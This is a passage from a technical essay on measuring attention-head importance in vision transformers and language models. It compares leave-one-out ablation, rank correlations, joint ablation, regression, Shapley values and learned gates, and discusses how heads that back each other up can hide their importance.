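where n is the number of heads and d is the difference between a head's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for random ones. Repeating the calculation for every image gives a whole distribution, which is more informative than its average.

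The global ranking should leave out the image under comparison, or the image will partly be agreeing with itself. In the three-head example this makes a striking difference to the average correlation:

| | Image included in the global ranking | Image left out |
|---|---|---|
| Signed scores | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Absolute scores | 0.85 | 0.40 |

The two rankings disagree because A and B are nearly tied. Leaving out any image except image 1 raises B's mean to 0.107 and puts it ahead of A, although B is behind A on the omitted image. With 1,000 images, leaving one out rarely changes the ranking much, but it takes no extra work and protects against heads like B.

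The local and global rankings should also use the same kind of score. Comparing signed means with absolute local scores gives a correlation of −0.5 on all ten images, and most of that disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

Sampling error can also lower the correlation, since the global ranking is only an estimate. To check this, one can randomly split the dataset in half, rank the heads on each half and correlate the two rankings. If those rankings correlate at 0.95 but a typical image's ranking correlates with the global one at only 0.30, more images won't close the gap.

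A correlation over all 144 heads treats every rank alike. If most heads have scores close to zero on a given image, their order is nearly arbitrary, and the correlation can be low even when the two rankings agree perfectly on the few heads that matter. Counting how many heads two top-10 lists share avoids this problem. Two random lists of 10 out of 144 share 10 × 10/144 = 0.69 heads on average. They share none about 48% of the time and three or more about 2% of the time. An overlap of five heads between an image's top 10 and the global top 10 is therefore far above chance, even though half of the image's list is missing from the global one.

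Random lists may be too easy a standard, because some heads could matter for any input. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) dealt with this problem in a 1,600-head language model that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital records. At positions in the text where the model wasn't choosing a code, the scoring procedure still classified 309 heads as helpful and 282 as harmful. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's importance at these positions from its importance where the model was choosing one.

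Overlap also doesn't measure how much the differences between two lists matter. If two heads are almost interchangeable, swapping one for the other changes the list but not the prediction. The direct test is to compare the effects of the global list and the image's own list on that image. Saha Roy ran this test on the records by copying the outputs of selected heads into the model's run on another patient's record and measuring how much of the original choice this restored. For the first letter of a code, the top 40 heads in the global ranking restored 86% of the model's preference. Across the kinds of choice tested, the global lists came within four percentage points of lists of the same length made for each record.

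This agreement is probably closer than one should expect for photographs, because all the records involve the same narrow task, while ImageNet mixes macaws with fences and sunglasses. The lists for single records were also at a disadvantage because they were unreliable: each record contained only about 20 choices of a first letter from which to rank 1,600 heads. A vision transformer's leave-one-out scores for one image don't have this problem. The top head on an image's own list is by definition the one whose removal affects that image most, so when only one head is removed, the global choice can at best match it.

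## Which heads matter everywhere and which only for some images

Li and colleagues computed their four scores for every head on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 20 classes. On average, heads 4 and 9 of layer 0 are very important by both the probability drop and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The scores for the layer's output show that removing head 9 considerably changes the update to the CLS token, while removing head 4 considerably changes the updates to the patches.

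Both heads also stood out for the macaw. The third head that did, head 5 of layer 11, is not among those that Li and colleagues name as standing out on average. Someone who used the global ranking to explain the macaw prediction would find two heads that do much the same thing for every photograph, and could miss the one that attends to the bird.

Two different scores single out the same heads. This matters because one of them, the drop in the true class's probability, is limited on many images from the badly predicted classes, where that probability can hardly fall. A head that lowers it by 0.60 on each of the 500 well-predicted images and doesn't lower it on the rest has a mean drop of only 0.30. The other score, the divergence, doesn't have this problem.

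A head can have high average importance without mattering equally on every image. Heads 4 and 9 are especially important for some groups of images, and those groups may account for a good part of the two heads' averages.

Li and colleagues examined four pretrained vision transformers with different image resolutions and numbers of heads and reported consistent findings. The findings can only be consistent about the kinds of heads a model contains, because head 4 of one model has no special relation to head 4 of another.

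### What the class selection does to the spread

Li and colleagues plot the true class's probability after ablation, and their choice of classes accounts for much of the plot's very wide band. Suppose this probability averages 0.95 in the best-predicted classes and 0.15 in the worst. Because the two groups are the same size, the gap alone produces a standard deviation of 0.40, even if ablating the head changes nothing.

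Plotting the drop instead would remove this effect, but the choice of classes would still widen the band. If a head's drop in probability is 0.30 on every image in the best classes and 0.02 on every image in the worst, the standard deviation is 0.14. Much of that spread could arise because a probability near zero can't fall far, even if the head has the same function in both groups. A random sample of ImageNet would include more images between the two extremes and probably give a narrower band.

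Li and colleagues report means and standard deviations, but not the rank correlation between the heads' order on single images and their order by mean score. That correlation can't be calculated from the means and standard deviations alone. Suppose one head scores 0.15 on half of the images and 0.05 on the other half, while another scores 0.10 on half and 0 on the other half. Their means are 0.10 and 0.05, and both standard deviations are 0.05. The first head scores higher on every image if both heads have their high scores on the same images, but on only half of the images if they have their high scores on opposite halves.

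### Variation and depth

In the two scores for the layer's output, the standard deviation across images grows from early to late layers. Li and colleagues conclude that image content influences head importance more in later layers. Head 4 of layer 1, by contrast, has a large average effect on the patches and a small standard deviation. It hardly affects the prediction, though, because a head in the next layer has a similar function.

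Some of this trend follows from how a vision transformer works. At layer 0 the CLS token is still the same for every photograph, and each patch token contains only its own 256 pixels and its position. A head at that depth can respond to a colour or an edge within a patch, but not to a face or a fence that spans several patches. By layer 11 every token can contain information from the whole image, so the heads can respond to much more.

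The trend describes the output of each layer, not the effect on the prediction. The standard deviation may also be larger simply because the mean is larger, so dividing the standard deviation by the mean would be a fairer way to compare layers.

### Fixed and content-dependent attention

To find which heads behave alike on all images, Li and colleagues compared the attention matrices of all 144 heads on all 1,000 images. In the part of each matrix that links patches with patches, they set roughly the strongest 1% of the entries to one and the rest to zero, leaving about two nonzero entries per patch. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, on the resulting 144,000 matrices. Then they drew a map that places matrices with similar compressed versions close together.

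Some heads form an isolated cluster on this map, with the matrices from different images all in the same place. Others scatter across one large cloud. Looking at individual heads, Li and colleagues identified 13 attention patterns, which combine four basic shapes in the matrix:

- Diagonal: each patch attends to itself or to a patch at a fixed offset, such as the one above.
- Horizontal: each patch attends to several others in its own row of the image.
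- Vertical: many patches attend to the same few patches, such as those showing a cat's face.
- Block: the patches within a region attend to one another, such as a cat's face and body.

Diagonal and horizontal patterns are usually the same whatever the image shows, and they occur mostly in lower layers. In layer 1, for example, four heads each attend to a different neighbouring patch, on the right, below, on the left or above. Two experts who tried the tool compared such heads to the filters of a convolutional network, which also combine each pixel with its neighbours. Vertical and block patterns depend on the image's content and occur mostly in higher layers.

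The CLS token's attention shows a similar trend with depth. Head 9 of layer 0 has a cluster to itself, so its CLS attention is much the same for every image. Head 4 of layer 0 is equally consistent, with patches attending mainly to themselves across the dataset. The two heads that dominate the averages therefore both have fixed attention patterns.

Fixed heads don't necessarily matter for every image, nor content-dependent heads for only some. The four directional heads in layer 1 are fixed too, and at least one of them can be removed with barely any change in the prediction. A head's output, AV, can also vary between images even when its attention matrix A is fixed. A head that always copies from the patch on the right will copy information about feathers in one photograph and fence posts in another, and the later layers may depend on that information for only one of the two. Keeping only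 the strongest 1% of the entries also discards their strengths, so a head can have the same pattern on two images but attend much more weakly on one of them.

Averaging attention over a dataset can make content-dependent heads look fixed. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) took a DINOv2 model with 16 heads per layer and averaged each last-layer head's attention maps over ImageNet's validation images. Each head's average map was concentrated mainly around the centre. A head that always attends to the centre would produce such a map, but so would a head that follows the main object, because photographers tend to centre it.

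Nozawa and colleagues note that the heads of a standard DINOv2 model capture different content within an image. But the differences can be small. In a photograph of doughnuts in front of a box, all 16 heads attended at least partly to the box.

### One head with opposite effects

Head 9 of layer 11 is the clearest example of a head whose effect depends on the image. It raises the probability of "sunglass" on one photograph and lowers that of "overskirt" on another. Li and colleagues use a single model for the illustrations in the main part of their paper, so the head has the same weights in both cases. Layer 11 is the last attention layer, so no later head can compensate for this one's removal.

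Partial pruning shows that both effects come from the attention between the CLS token and the patches. In the overskirt photograph, the patches hardly attend to the CLS token, so the harm comes from the information the CLS token takes from the patches that show the fence.

A second head is also important for the sunglass photograph. The model also gives "jersey" a high probability, and in head 10 of layer 11 the CLS token attends only to the jersey. Removing head 9 makes "sunglass" much less likely and "jersey" more likely, while removing head 10 does the reverse. Measured by the probability drop, head 9 is therefore very helpful and head 10 very harmful.

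But head 10 is harmful only because the label is "sunglass". The person in the photograph is wearing a jersey, and if ImageNet had labelled the picture "jersey", the two heads' importance scores would have swapped signs.

The two photographs can't show how often a head's effect changes sign, because Li and colleagues chose them to illustrate how the tool helps diagnose predictions. Counting the positive and negative drops in the column for head 9 would show how often its effect changes sign across their 1,000 images.

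### Choosing heads separately for each image

If different images need different heads, a model could save computation by running only the heads that the current image needs. Meng, Li and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt at this for vision transformers in *AdaViT*. They started from a model with 19 layers of seven heads and added a small decision network before every layer except the first. Each network uses the current tokens to compute which patches and heads to keep and whether to skip the attention step or the MLP. They trained the decision networks together with the transformer, using a loss that penalises wrong answers and departures from a computing budget.

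The resulting model used an average of about 4.5 of the seven heads per layer. Using fewer heads, patches and layers reduced the computation per image from 8.5 to 3.9 billion operations, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 81.9% to 81.1%. When Meng and colleagues replaced the learned choice of heads with a random choice that used a similar amount of computation, accuracy was 57.4%.

This gap shows that the choice of heads matters, but not that it has to differ between images. If a few heads are necessary for every image, a random choice will often drop them, whereas a good fixed list would always keep them. A better test would run each image with the heads selected for another image. The random choice also put the model in a state it hadn't been trained for. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this and also fine-tuned models with random choices, but these models still did clearly worse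 than those with the learned selection.

The analysis counts the heads the model keeps at each depth but doesn't identify them. The model kept relatively many in the early layers and in the last few. Total computation also varied by class. Shoe shops, barber shops and toy shops received the most, while parachutes and kites were among the classes that received the least. Cluttered scenes therefore use more of the network, but we can't tell from these figures whether a barber shop and a toy shop use the same heads.

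Meng and colleagues also tried a milder way of switching heads off. They replaced the attention matrix with the identity matrix, so that each token receives only its own value vector, much as in head 4 of layer 0. Accuracy was 81.7% with half of the heads switched off this way, compared with 80.3% with half removed entirely. In this model, which was trained to cope with the change, many heads could stop moving information between patches with almost no loss of accuracy, as long as they still processed each patch separately.

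*Prompt-Guided Attention Head Selection for Focus-Oriented Image Retrieval* (Nozawa, Lin and colleagues, 2025) selects heads for one object within an image. The task is to find other photographs containing an object the user has marked, for example with a box. For every head in the last layer, the method sums the CLS token's attention to the patches inside the box. It keeps the five heads with the highest sums, sets the others to zero and scales up the remaining outputs to compensate. It needs no retraining.

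On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects each, the share of correct images among the first 100 results rose from 57.4% to 60.6% for the Base version of DINOv2 and from 52.6% to 55.7% for a CLIP model of the same size. The Small version of DINOv2 has only six heads per layer, and keeping five of them made almost no difference (54.8% to 54.9%). Nozawa and colleagues suspect that six heads are too few to specialise in different objects. The Giant version has 24 heads in its last layer and did best with only one.

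Two boxes on the same photograph can lead to different selections of heads, and "sunglass" and "jersey" are a similar case, so which heads are useful may depend on the question as well as the image. But Nozawa and colleagues choose heads by their attention, which is an unreliable guide to importance. Their baseline uses all the heads, and keeping the same five for every image might produce part of the gain if some last-layer heads are generally unhelpful for retrieval.

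The 2026 paper by Nozawa and colleagues offers a further comparison. They trained one model in the standard DINOv2 way and another with two additional losses, which teach it to match selected heads with particular regions of the image. In the second model, the heads attend to more varied places. The share of correct results on COCO was:

| Training | All heads | Heads selected for each object |
|---|---|---|
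| Standard DINOv2 | 54.2% | 55.2% |
| With the two additional losses | 52.7% | 55.9% |

Selecting heads added 1.0 point in the standard model and 3.2 points in the model trained with the additional losses. This is consistent with selection helping more when the heads differ more. However, the additional losses apply the same selection procedure during training, so the second model was also trained to work with only some of its heads. It was slightly worse at ordinary classification. When Nozawa and colleagues classified each ImageNet image by its nearest neighbours, its accuracy was 80.3%, compared with 81.7% for the standard model.

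### Different datasets, different heads

A global ranking of heads is based on one dataset and may differ on another. The single-head removals in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* look quite different from the results of Li and colleagues. In the Chinese CLIP model, the five heads whose removal helped most were all in the last three layers. Removing any one of the 24 heads in the first two layers changed recall by at most 0.3 points, so none of them resembles the two dominant heads that Li and colleagues found in layer 0.

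The method of ablation could explain this difference. It multiplies the attention to all image tokens by 0.1 and then rescales each row so that it sums to one again. If a token gives a share c of its attention to the CLS token, the share left for the image tokens is

0.1(1 − c) / [0.1(1 − c) + c].

For c = 0.5 the image tokens' share falls from 50% to 9%, which is close to a real ablation, but for c = 0.01 it falls only from 99% to 91%. A head like head 4 of layer 0, in which patches attend almost entirely to themselves, would therefore barely change. A head like head 9 would also barely change, because its CLS token already attends mostly to itself. So the method can hardly detect the two kinds of head that Li and colleagues found most important.

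The results in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* are more useful for comparing datasets because the method stays the same. The paper also describes a search for the best group of heads to suppress, using about 1,000 image-caption pairs. On a Chinese version of Flickr30k, a collection of everyday photographs, the unmodified model had a mean recall of 80.42%. Suppressing heads selected on that collection raised it to 83.28%. Suppressing heads selected on another collection of everyday photographs raised it to 82.94%, which is nearly nine tenths of that improvement.

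In an English CLIP model, suppressing a group of heads chosen using ordinary photographs raised the share of searches with a correct first result from 74.8% to 77.4% on other natural images. But on pictures of program code, formulas and Chinese text, the same change lowered the share from 17.1% to 14.6%. Nearly all of that loss came from the pictures of code, where the share fell from 27.7% to 20.3%.

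The paper attributes the loss partly to the difference between the two kinds of images and partly to CLIP's inability to reason about code or translate text. The second explanation works for translation, where the original model found the right picture in only 2.7% of searches. It doesn't explain why suppressing these heads made the results for code so much worse. Some heads that worsen results on photographs are probably useful for pictures of text.

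In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) directly compared the top heads for six image datasets. These heads were in the language model of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, not in the separate vision transformer that supplies its image tokens. They ranked the heads by how well the vectors the model uses to produce the class names explain the variation in each head's output. They then compared the datasets' top 16 heads using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 16 that share eight heads have a similarity of 8/24, or one third.

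Datasets with related subjects, such as MNIST and SVHN (both digits) or two collections of aerial and satellite images, had more heads in common. Basile and colleagues then reversed the sign of the selected heads' outputs, which is harsher than removing the heads because it subtracts their contributions instead of leaving them out. Reversing each dataset's own 16 heads reduced accuracy to 28% of its original level on MNIST and 1% on traffic signs, but only to 94% on photographs of textures. Reversing 16 random heads from the same layers typically left at least 88% of the original accuracy.

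Altering the heads selected for one dataset also reduced accuracy more on similar datasets. Altering those selected for digits greatly reduced accuracy on traffic signs, and Basile and colleagues suggest that certain heads help to recognise numbers in all three datasets.

The two digit datasets have the same class names, so the ranking searches for the same words in both, which makes their overlap less surprising. The damage to traffic signs is better evidence that the datasets depend on shared heads. However, the model has to answer with the exact name of the sign, and the names of speed-limit signs presumably contain numbers. Reversing the digit heads may have stopped the model from writing those numbers, even if it could still recognise them in the image.

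## Heads that cover for one another

Most of the scores so far come from removing one head while the others stay in place. A head that does essential work can still score zero if another head does the same work.

Two heads, J and K, might both detect feathers. On a photograph of a bird, the model assigns the true class a probability of 0.80 if at least one of them is present and 0.20 if both are removed. Removing either head alone changes nothing because the other is still there. Each therefore has a leave-one-out score of 0, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.60.

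Averaging over more images doesn't help, because the mean of zeros is still zero. Pruning the lowest-scoring heads would delete both J and K.

### A backup that works on some images

Now let K miss the feathers on one image in ten, perhaps because the bird is too small. A third head, L, adds 0.10 to the probability on every image, whatever else is in place. The probability drops are:

| Removed | Images 1–9 | Image 10 | Mean |
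|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| K | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| J and K | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

L has the highest mean of the three heads, but on image 10 J's score is six times L's, so the local and global rankings disagree. J does the same work on all ten images. The rankings disagree only because K compensates for J on the other nine images but not on image 10. Without K, J would score 0.60 on every image and come first in every ranking.

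J's scores look much like those of head B in the earlier ten-image example, which scored 0.80 on one image and 0.02 on the rest. The score matrix doesn't distinguish the two cases, even though J matters on all the images and B was supposed to matter on only one.

Joint ablation, which removes several heads at once, does distinguish them. If removing two heads together does more damage than the sum of removing each alone, they probably cover for each other. Testing every pair among 144 heads takes 10,296 runs per image, which is feasible for one image but adds up to more than ten million runs for 1,000. Testing every group of three would take 487,344 runs per image. Michel and colleagues considered searching through combinations impractical and ranked heads by gradient score instead. That score also misses backups, because if either head is enough on its own, slightly weakening one changes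 nothing and both gradients are zero.

A score can also be near zero without any backup, because positive and negative effects cancel out. Liu and colleagues examined a unit in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. It was very active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". They split its effect into 16,384 routes through the next two layers and found strong positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled out.

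### The pair in layers 1 and 2

Li and colleagues found a likely example of one head backing up another in a vision transformer. In head 4 of layer 1, every patch attends to the patch above it. This head strongly affects its layer but hardly affects the prediction. Head 3 of layer 2 has the same attention pattern, and Li and colleagues believe that this overlap hides the first head's importance.

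The two heads aren't exact duplicates, because together they can carry information down two rows of patches, one row per layer, while either alone can carry it down only one. This difference may matter for only some photographs, as with K.

The evidence for this pair is that their attention patterns are similar. Li and colleagues removed only one head at a time and left interactions between heads for future work. Without a joint ablation, it remains possible that the model makes little use of these heads' output.

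The macaw prediction depends on each of the three high-scoring heads when the rest of the model is in place, so the expert was right that those three matter. The expert was wrong to rule out the other 141 heads. Some may be idle, but others may have low leave-one-out scores only because another head makes up for their removal.

*Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for redundant heads in the image encoders of CLIP models. Removing the heads it classifies as redundant hardly changes the model's attention maps, while removing the same number of random heads visibly distorts them. This could be because other heads provide the same information, or because the removed heads were idle. Removing the redundant heads together with their counterparts would help distinguish these explanations.

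Removing heads together can also help a model. The paper identifies "interfering" heads, which often attend to the background. Removing them from a ViT-B/16 raised accuracy on the group of Waterbirds images it handled worst from 47.0% to 60.1%, while removing random heads raised it only to 49.9%.

### Self-repair in language models

The most detailed evidence that later parts of a network make up for a missing one comes from language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured the importance of each attention layer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the predicted word without passing through later layers. The ablation effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output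 on another prompt.

For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer changed the logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some of the later MLPs, which had been lowering the logit, also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so the compensation can't be a result of training with parts missing.

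In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens there was hardly any, and on others it more than made up for the loss, so the model did better without the head. Averaging over many tokens hides this variation. If heads in vision transformers behave similarly, compensation will produce many columns like J's, though less tidy.

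Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation rather than from other heads. In this step, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. For example, a head might contribute 0.5 to a logit of 15. If removing it causes the normalisation to enlarge the remaining 14.5 by 2%, the logit becomes 14.79, a fall of 0.21 rather than 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of self-repair.

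Vision transformers also normalise the CLS token before the final linear layer. If removing a head shrinks the token, normalisation enlarges the contributions that remain. So even a head in layer 11, which no later head can compensate for, may score lower than its direct contribution would suggest. On a misclassified image, this enlargement usually increases the wrong class's lead.

The direct effect could serve as a local score for image models. It would give J full credit even with K in place, as long as J writes its information straight to the CLS token. It is of little use for heads such as head 4 of layer 1, which affects the classification through the patches.

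### Removing a random quarter of the heads

Yang and colleagues applied random joint ablation to four video transformers, each with 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads in total. In each of 3,000 trials they removed a random 96 heads, a quarter of the total, using mean ablation. They then fitted a new linear classifier to the model's output and recorded how far its accuracy fell. A head's importance is the average fall over the trials that removed it:

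I(h) = (1/Nₕ) Σ D(Sₙ), summed over the trials in which Sₙ contains h.

Here Sₙ is the set of heads removed in trial n, D(Sₙ) is the loss of accuracy, and Nₕ is the number of trials that removed head h, about 750 of the 3,000.

Even a head that does nothing gets a large I(h), because 95 other heads are missing in the same trials, so only the differences between heads are informative. Subtracting the average loss in the trials that kept the head would estimate the head's own effect, but would barely change the ranking.

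The method can detect backups. When J is among the removed heads, K is missing too in about a quarter of the trials, so on images where both normally work, J's average effect is about 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 instead of 0. With two backups, both would be missing in only about 6% of those trials, and the effect would shrink to roughly 0.04. The score therefore understates a head's role more when the head has more backups.

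Yang and colleagues ranked the heads separately for two tasks. "Action" requires recognising ten kinds of action, such as throwing or folding, and "Object" requires recognising nine activities that involve musical instruments. The table compares the two rankings and shows how accuracy on Action changed when they removed the top or bottom quarter of the Action ranking:

| Model | Rank correlation between tasks | Heads in both top quarters | Top quarter removed | Bottom quarter removed |
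|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 0.61 | 57 of 96 | −34.3 points | +3.9 points |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.43 | 51 of 96 | −27.9 points | +12.9 points |
| VideoMAE | 0.43 | 46 of 96 | −25.7 points | +6.1 points |
| VideoMAE V2 | 0.17 | 34 of 96 | −23.9 points | +8.6 points |

Two random sets of 96 would share 24 heads on average, so all four models have heads that matter for both tasks. But a correlation of 0.17 is weak, and even at 0.61 many heads can rank differently on the two tasks. Some of the disagreement may be noise. Comparing head rankings from two halves of the 3,000 trials for the same task would show how much.

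The gains in the last column are probably too high. Yang and colleagues appear to have ranked the heads and tested the result on the same 280 Action videos, which favours removing heads that happened to hurt accuracy on those videos. On the other three tasks, removing the lowest-ranked quarter of V-JEPA 2's heads changed accuracy by 0 to 3.2 points.

The Action ranking also predicts damage on other tasks. In V-JEPA, removing the top quarter of heads in this ranking lowered scores by 30.6 points on Object, 31.1 on judging whether something moves left or right, and 19.3 on judging whether an action succeeds. When Yang and colleagues kept only the top half of the heads, the distances between the model's representations of different videos stayed close to the original ones. When they kept only the bottom half, the representations became more alike, which may be why removing the top heads lowers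 scores on so many tasks.

### The short-range quarter

I(h) doesn't capture everything about the heads' joint role, because removing the top-ranked quarter can do less damage than removing a different quarter. Yang and colleagues also ranked V-JEPA's heads by the average distance to the patches they attend to. Removing the 96 heads with the shortest range lowered accuracy on Action by 43.6 points, compared with 34.3 for the 96 heads with the highest importance. The two sets have limited overlap. Removing the short-range quarter also lowered accuracy on Action more in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, while in VideoMAE the two losses were similar.

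Random trials almost never remove all 96 short-range heads at once. A random quarter of the heads contains 24 of them on average, and rarely more than 35. The score therefore measures the effect of removing some short-range heads, when the rest can perhaps still do the job, and not the effect of removing them all.

Yang and colleagues suggest that short-range heads in successive layers pass information along step by step. To test this, they changed the central token of a video very slightly and measured the effect on tokens at the edge of the frame, first with only the shorter-range half of the heads and then with only the longer-range half. The longer-range half had a stronger effect on the edge tokens in the early layers, but the shorter-range half overtook it in later layers. Such a relay could still work after losing a few heads at each stage, but fail when most of them are missing.

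Depth could explain part of the result, though. Short-range heads are most common in the middle layers, so removing them concentrates the damage there. A useful comparison would be to remove a random quarter of the heads, taking as many from each layer as in the short-range removal.

Much of what the short-range heads do seems to be the same for every video. Yang and colleagues replaced the attention weights of the removed heads with fixed ones that depend only on the distance and direction between two tokens. The heads still collected information from the current video, but from positions that no longer depended on its content. This recovered 56% of the 43.6 points lost, compared with 27% of the loss from removing the top-ranked quarter of heads.

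Yang and colleagues measured all of this over datasets. Their score can't be computed for a single video because they refit the classifier after every ablation. With a fixed classifier, one could average the probability drop for one image over random sets of ablated heads, but this would take thousands of runs.

### Regression over ablated sets

Kim and colleagues do produce scores for single images, using the linear model mentioned earlier. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they first tried blocking the image information in one head at a time. In 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's logit. They then blocked many random sets of heads for the same image and fitted

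predicted logit = b + Σ θₕxₕ,

where xₕ is 1 if head h is intact and 0 if it is blocked. The coefficient θₕ is the head's score, which they call head attribution. Unlike a simple average over trials, the regression corrects for which other heads happened to be missing at the same time.

On average, the fit explained more than 77% of the variance in the logit for all ten models tested. The heads may still depend on one another, because a linear model can fit well even when one head fully backs up another. Suppose a result depends only on whether at least one of J and K is present. If the sets leave out each head with a probability of one half, a linear model still explains two thirds of the variance in that result.

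Kim and colleagues found signs of backups in another way. Starting with every head blocked, they restored heads in order of score until the logit had recovered 80% of the way. Starting from the intact model, they blocked heads in the same order until less than 20% was left. Blocking took many more heads than restoring, and the gap grew with model size. J and K would produce such a gap, since restoring either one is enough to recover the effect, but destroying it requires blocking both.

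The coefficients for a single image can be averaged over a dataset. Kim and colleagues scaled the logit separately for each image, so that it was 0 with all heads blocked and 1 with none blocked. An average of their coefficients would therefore give every image the same weight. Their 200 photographs were easy cases, each with one main object that the model named correctly. The main experiment did not include misclassified images, where a head's effect is more likely to be harmful.

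### Shapley values

The scores in this section all use the same quantity, the drop caused by removing a head, but they average it over different sets of missing heads. Leave-one-out scores use only the case in which nothing else is missing. The Shapley value covers every case. For a head h out of n,

φ(h) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with h) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other heads, |S| is the number of heads in S, and v is the true class's probability. The factorials give every size of set the same total weight. (Liu and colleagues describe the Shapley value as the mean over all sets. For more than two heads, a plain mean is a different score, the Banzhaf value, which a regression approximates if it leaves out each head half of the time.)

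For images 1 to 9, J and K each get 0.30, half of their joint effect. On image 10, J gets 0.60 and K gets 0. The means are 0.33 for J, 0.27 for K and 0.10 for L. J now ranks first or ties for first on every image and ranks first globally, so the disagreement that K caused is gone. K still ranks below L on image 10, which is correct because K contributes nothing there.

The values are impossible to calculate exactly for 144 heads, but one can estimate them by starting with no heads, adding them one at a time in a random order and recording how much each addition changes the result. One order takes 144 runs after the starting one and gives one estimate per head. A hundred orders for one image take about a hundred times as many runs as its leave-one-out scores.

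More seriously, a head added in random order joins a model that is, on average, missing half of its heads. Its contribution there may have little to do with its role in the intact model. Removing fewer heads at a time keeps the model closer to normal but gives less credit to heads with backups. I don't think any one setting is right for every purpose, so each score should be reported with the share of heads missing when it was measured.

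### Learned gates

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply the output of each head in a language model by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They adjust all the gates together to make the model's predictions on a dataset as good as possible, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. They then continue the fitting twice from the resulting gates, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0.

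A head supports the task if its gate stays high when pushed to close, and interferes with the task if its gate stays low when pushed to open. A head is irrelevant if its gate moves whichever way it is pushed.

With J and K, pressure to close the gates would remove one and keep the other, and chance could determine which. Nam and colleagues found a pattern like this when they repeated the fitting with ten random seeds. On a syntax task, 72.1% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B supported the task in at least one run, but only 1.2% did so in all ten. On mathematics problems, the figures were 81.1% and 38.3%. They conclude that the models contain several groups of heads that overlap little and are each sufficient for a task. A single run would find one such group and label many of the backups irrelevant.

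The gates describe a dataset. Fitting 144 of them to one photograph would mostly find a combination that pushes up the probability of that photograph's label, whether or not the intact model relies on those heads. The four remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | One image | Dataset | Result for J and K where both work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random joint ablation, a quarter removed | Yes, with a fixed classifier | Yes | About 0.15 each |
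| Regression, half removed | Yes | Yes, by averaging | 0.30 each |
| Shapley values | Yes, at a high cost | Yes, by averaging | 0.30 each |
| Learned gates | No | Yes | One kept, the other closed |

### Importance and pruning

Compensation also weakens the link between a head's importance and how much performance drops when the head is permanently deleted. In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) deleted heads at random from a translation model and from BERT, which have 144 heads each, then trained the models further. The full translation model scored about 28 or 29 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. Without 60% of its heads, it scored at most 0.15 points lower. BERT lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on average without half of its heads.

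They also compared deleting heads from the layers that earlier work had found important with deleting them from the other layers. With half of the heads gone, the English-to-Russian model scored 29.01 when it kept the "important" heads and 29.35 when it lost them. With three quarters gone, the scores were 28.48 and 28.35. Keeping the "important" heads gave the better score at three of the five pruning levels, and the gap was never more than 0.4 points. However, this test chose heads by their location, and ranking them individually might have worked better.

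Location did matter in one respect, since BERT did worse in 14 of 16 comparisons after losing its middle layers of heads than after losing the same number from the top and bottom. This is one reason to suspect that the depth of V-JEPA's short-range heads contributed to the damage from removing them.

Budhraja and colleagues let the remaining heads change and found that the changes were spread fairly evenly across them. This compensation differs from self-repair, which happens within a single run with all the weights fixed.

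*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that these two situations correspond to two definitions of importance. Studies that hold the other heads fixed mostly find little connection between a head's importance and how easy its attention pattern is to interpret, while those that let the other heads adapt tend to find that the heads left after pruning have recognisable functions. But if the remaining heads change a great deal while adapting, they no longer correspond one to one to the original heads, and their importance may reveal little about the model before pruning.

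## Between one image and the whole dataset: classes and clusters

We can also average a head's scores over a group of images, such as all the macaws. The dataset mean is then the average of the group means, each weighted by the group's share of the images. In the earlier ten-image example, head C's mean effect is 0.30 for images 1 to 5 and −0.30 for images 6 to 10. These two group means are enough to show what the head does, even though its effects cancel over the whole dataset. A group mean keeps the part of the interaction between heads and images that the group's images have in common.

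### One unit and 365 classes

The clearest demonstration comes from convolutional networks. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) used AlexNet, an early network of this type, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. They removed one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero. (A unit here is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image.)

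One unit in the last convolutional layer responded most strongly to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each class supplies only 1/365 of the test images, so these two drops account for (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points, roughly half of the overall loss.

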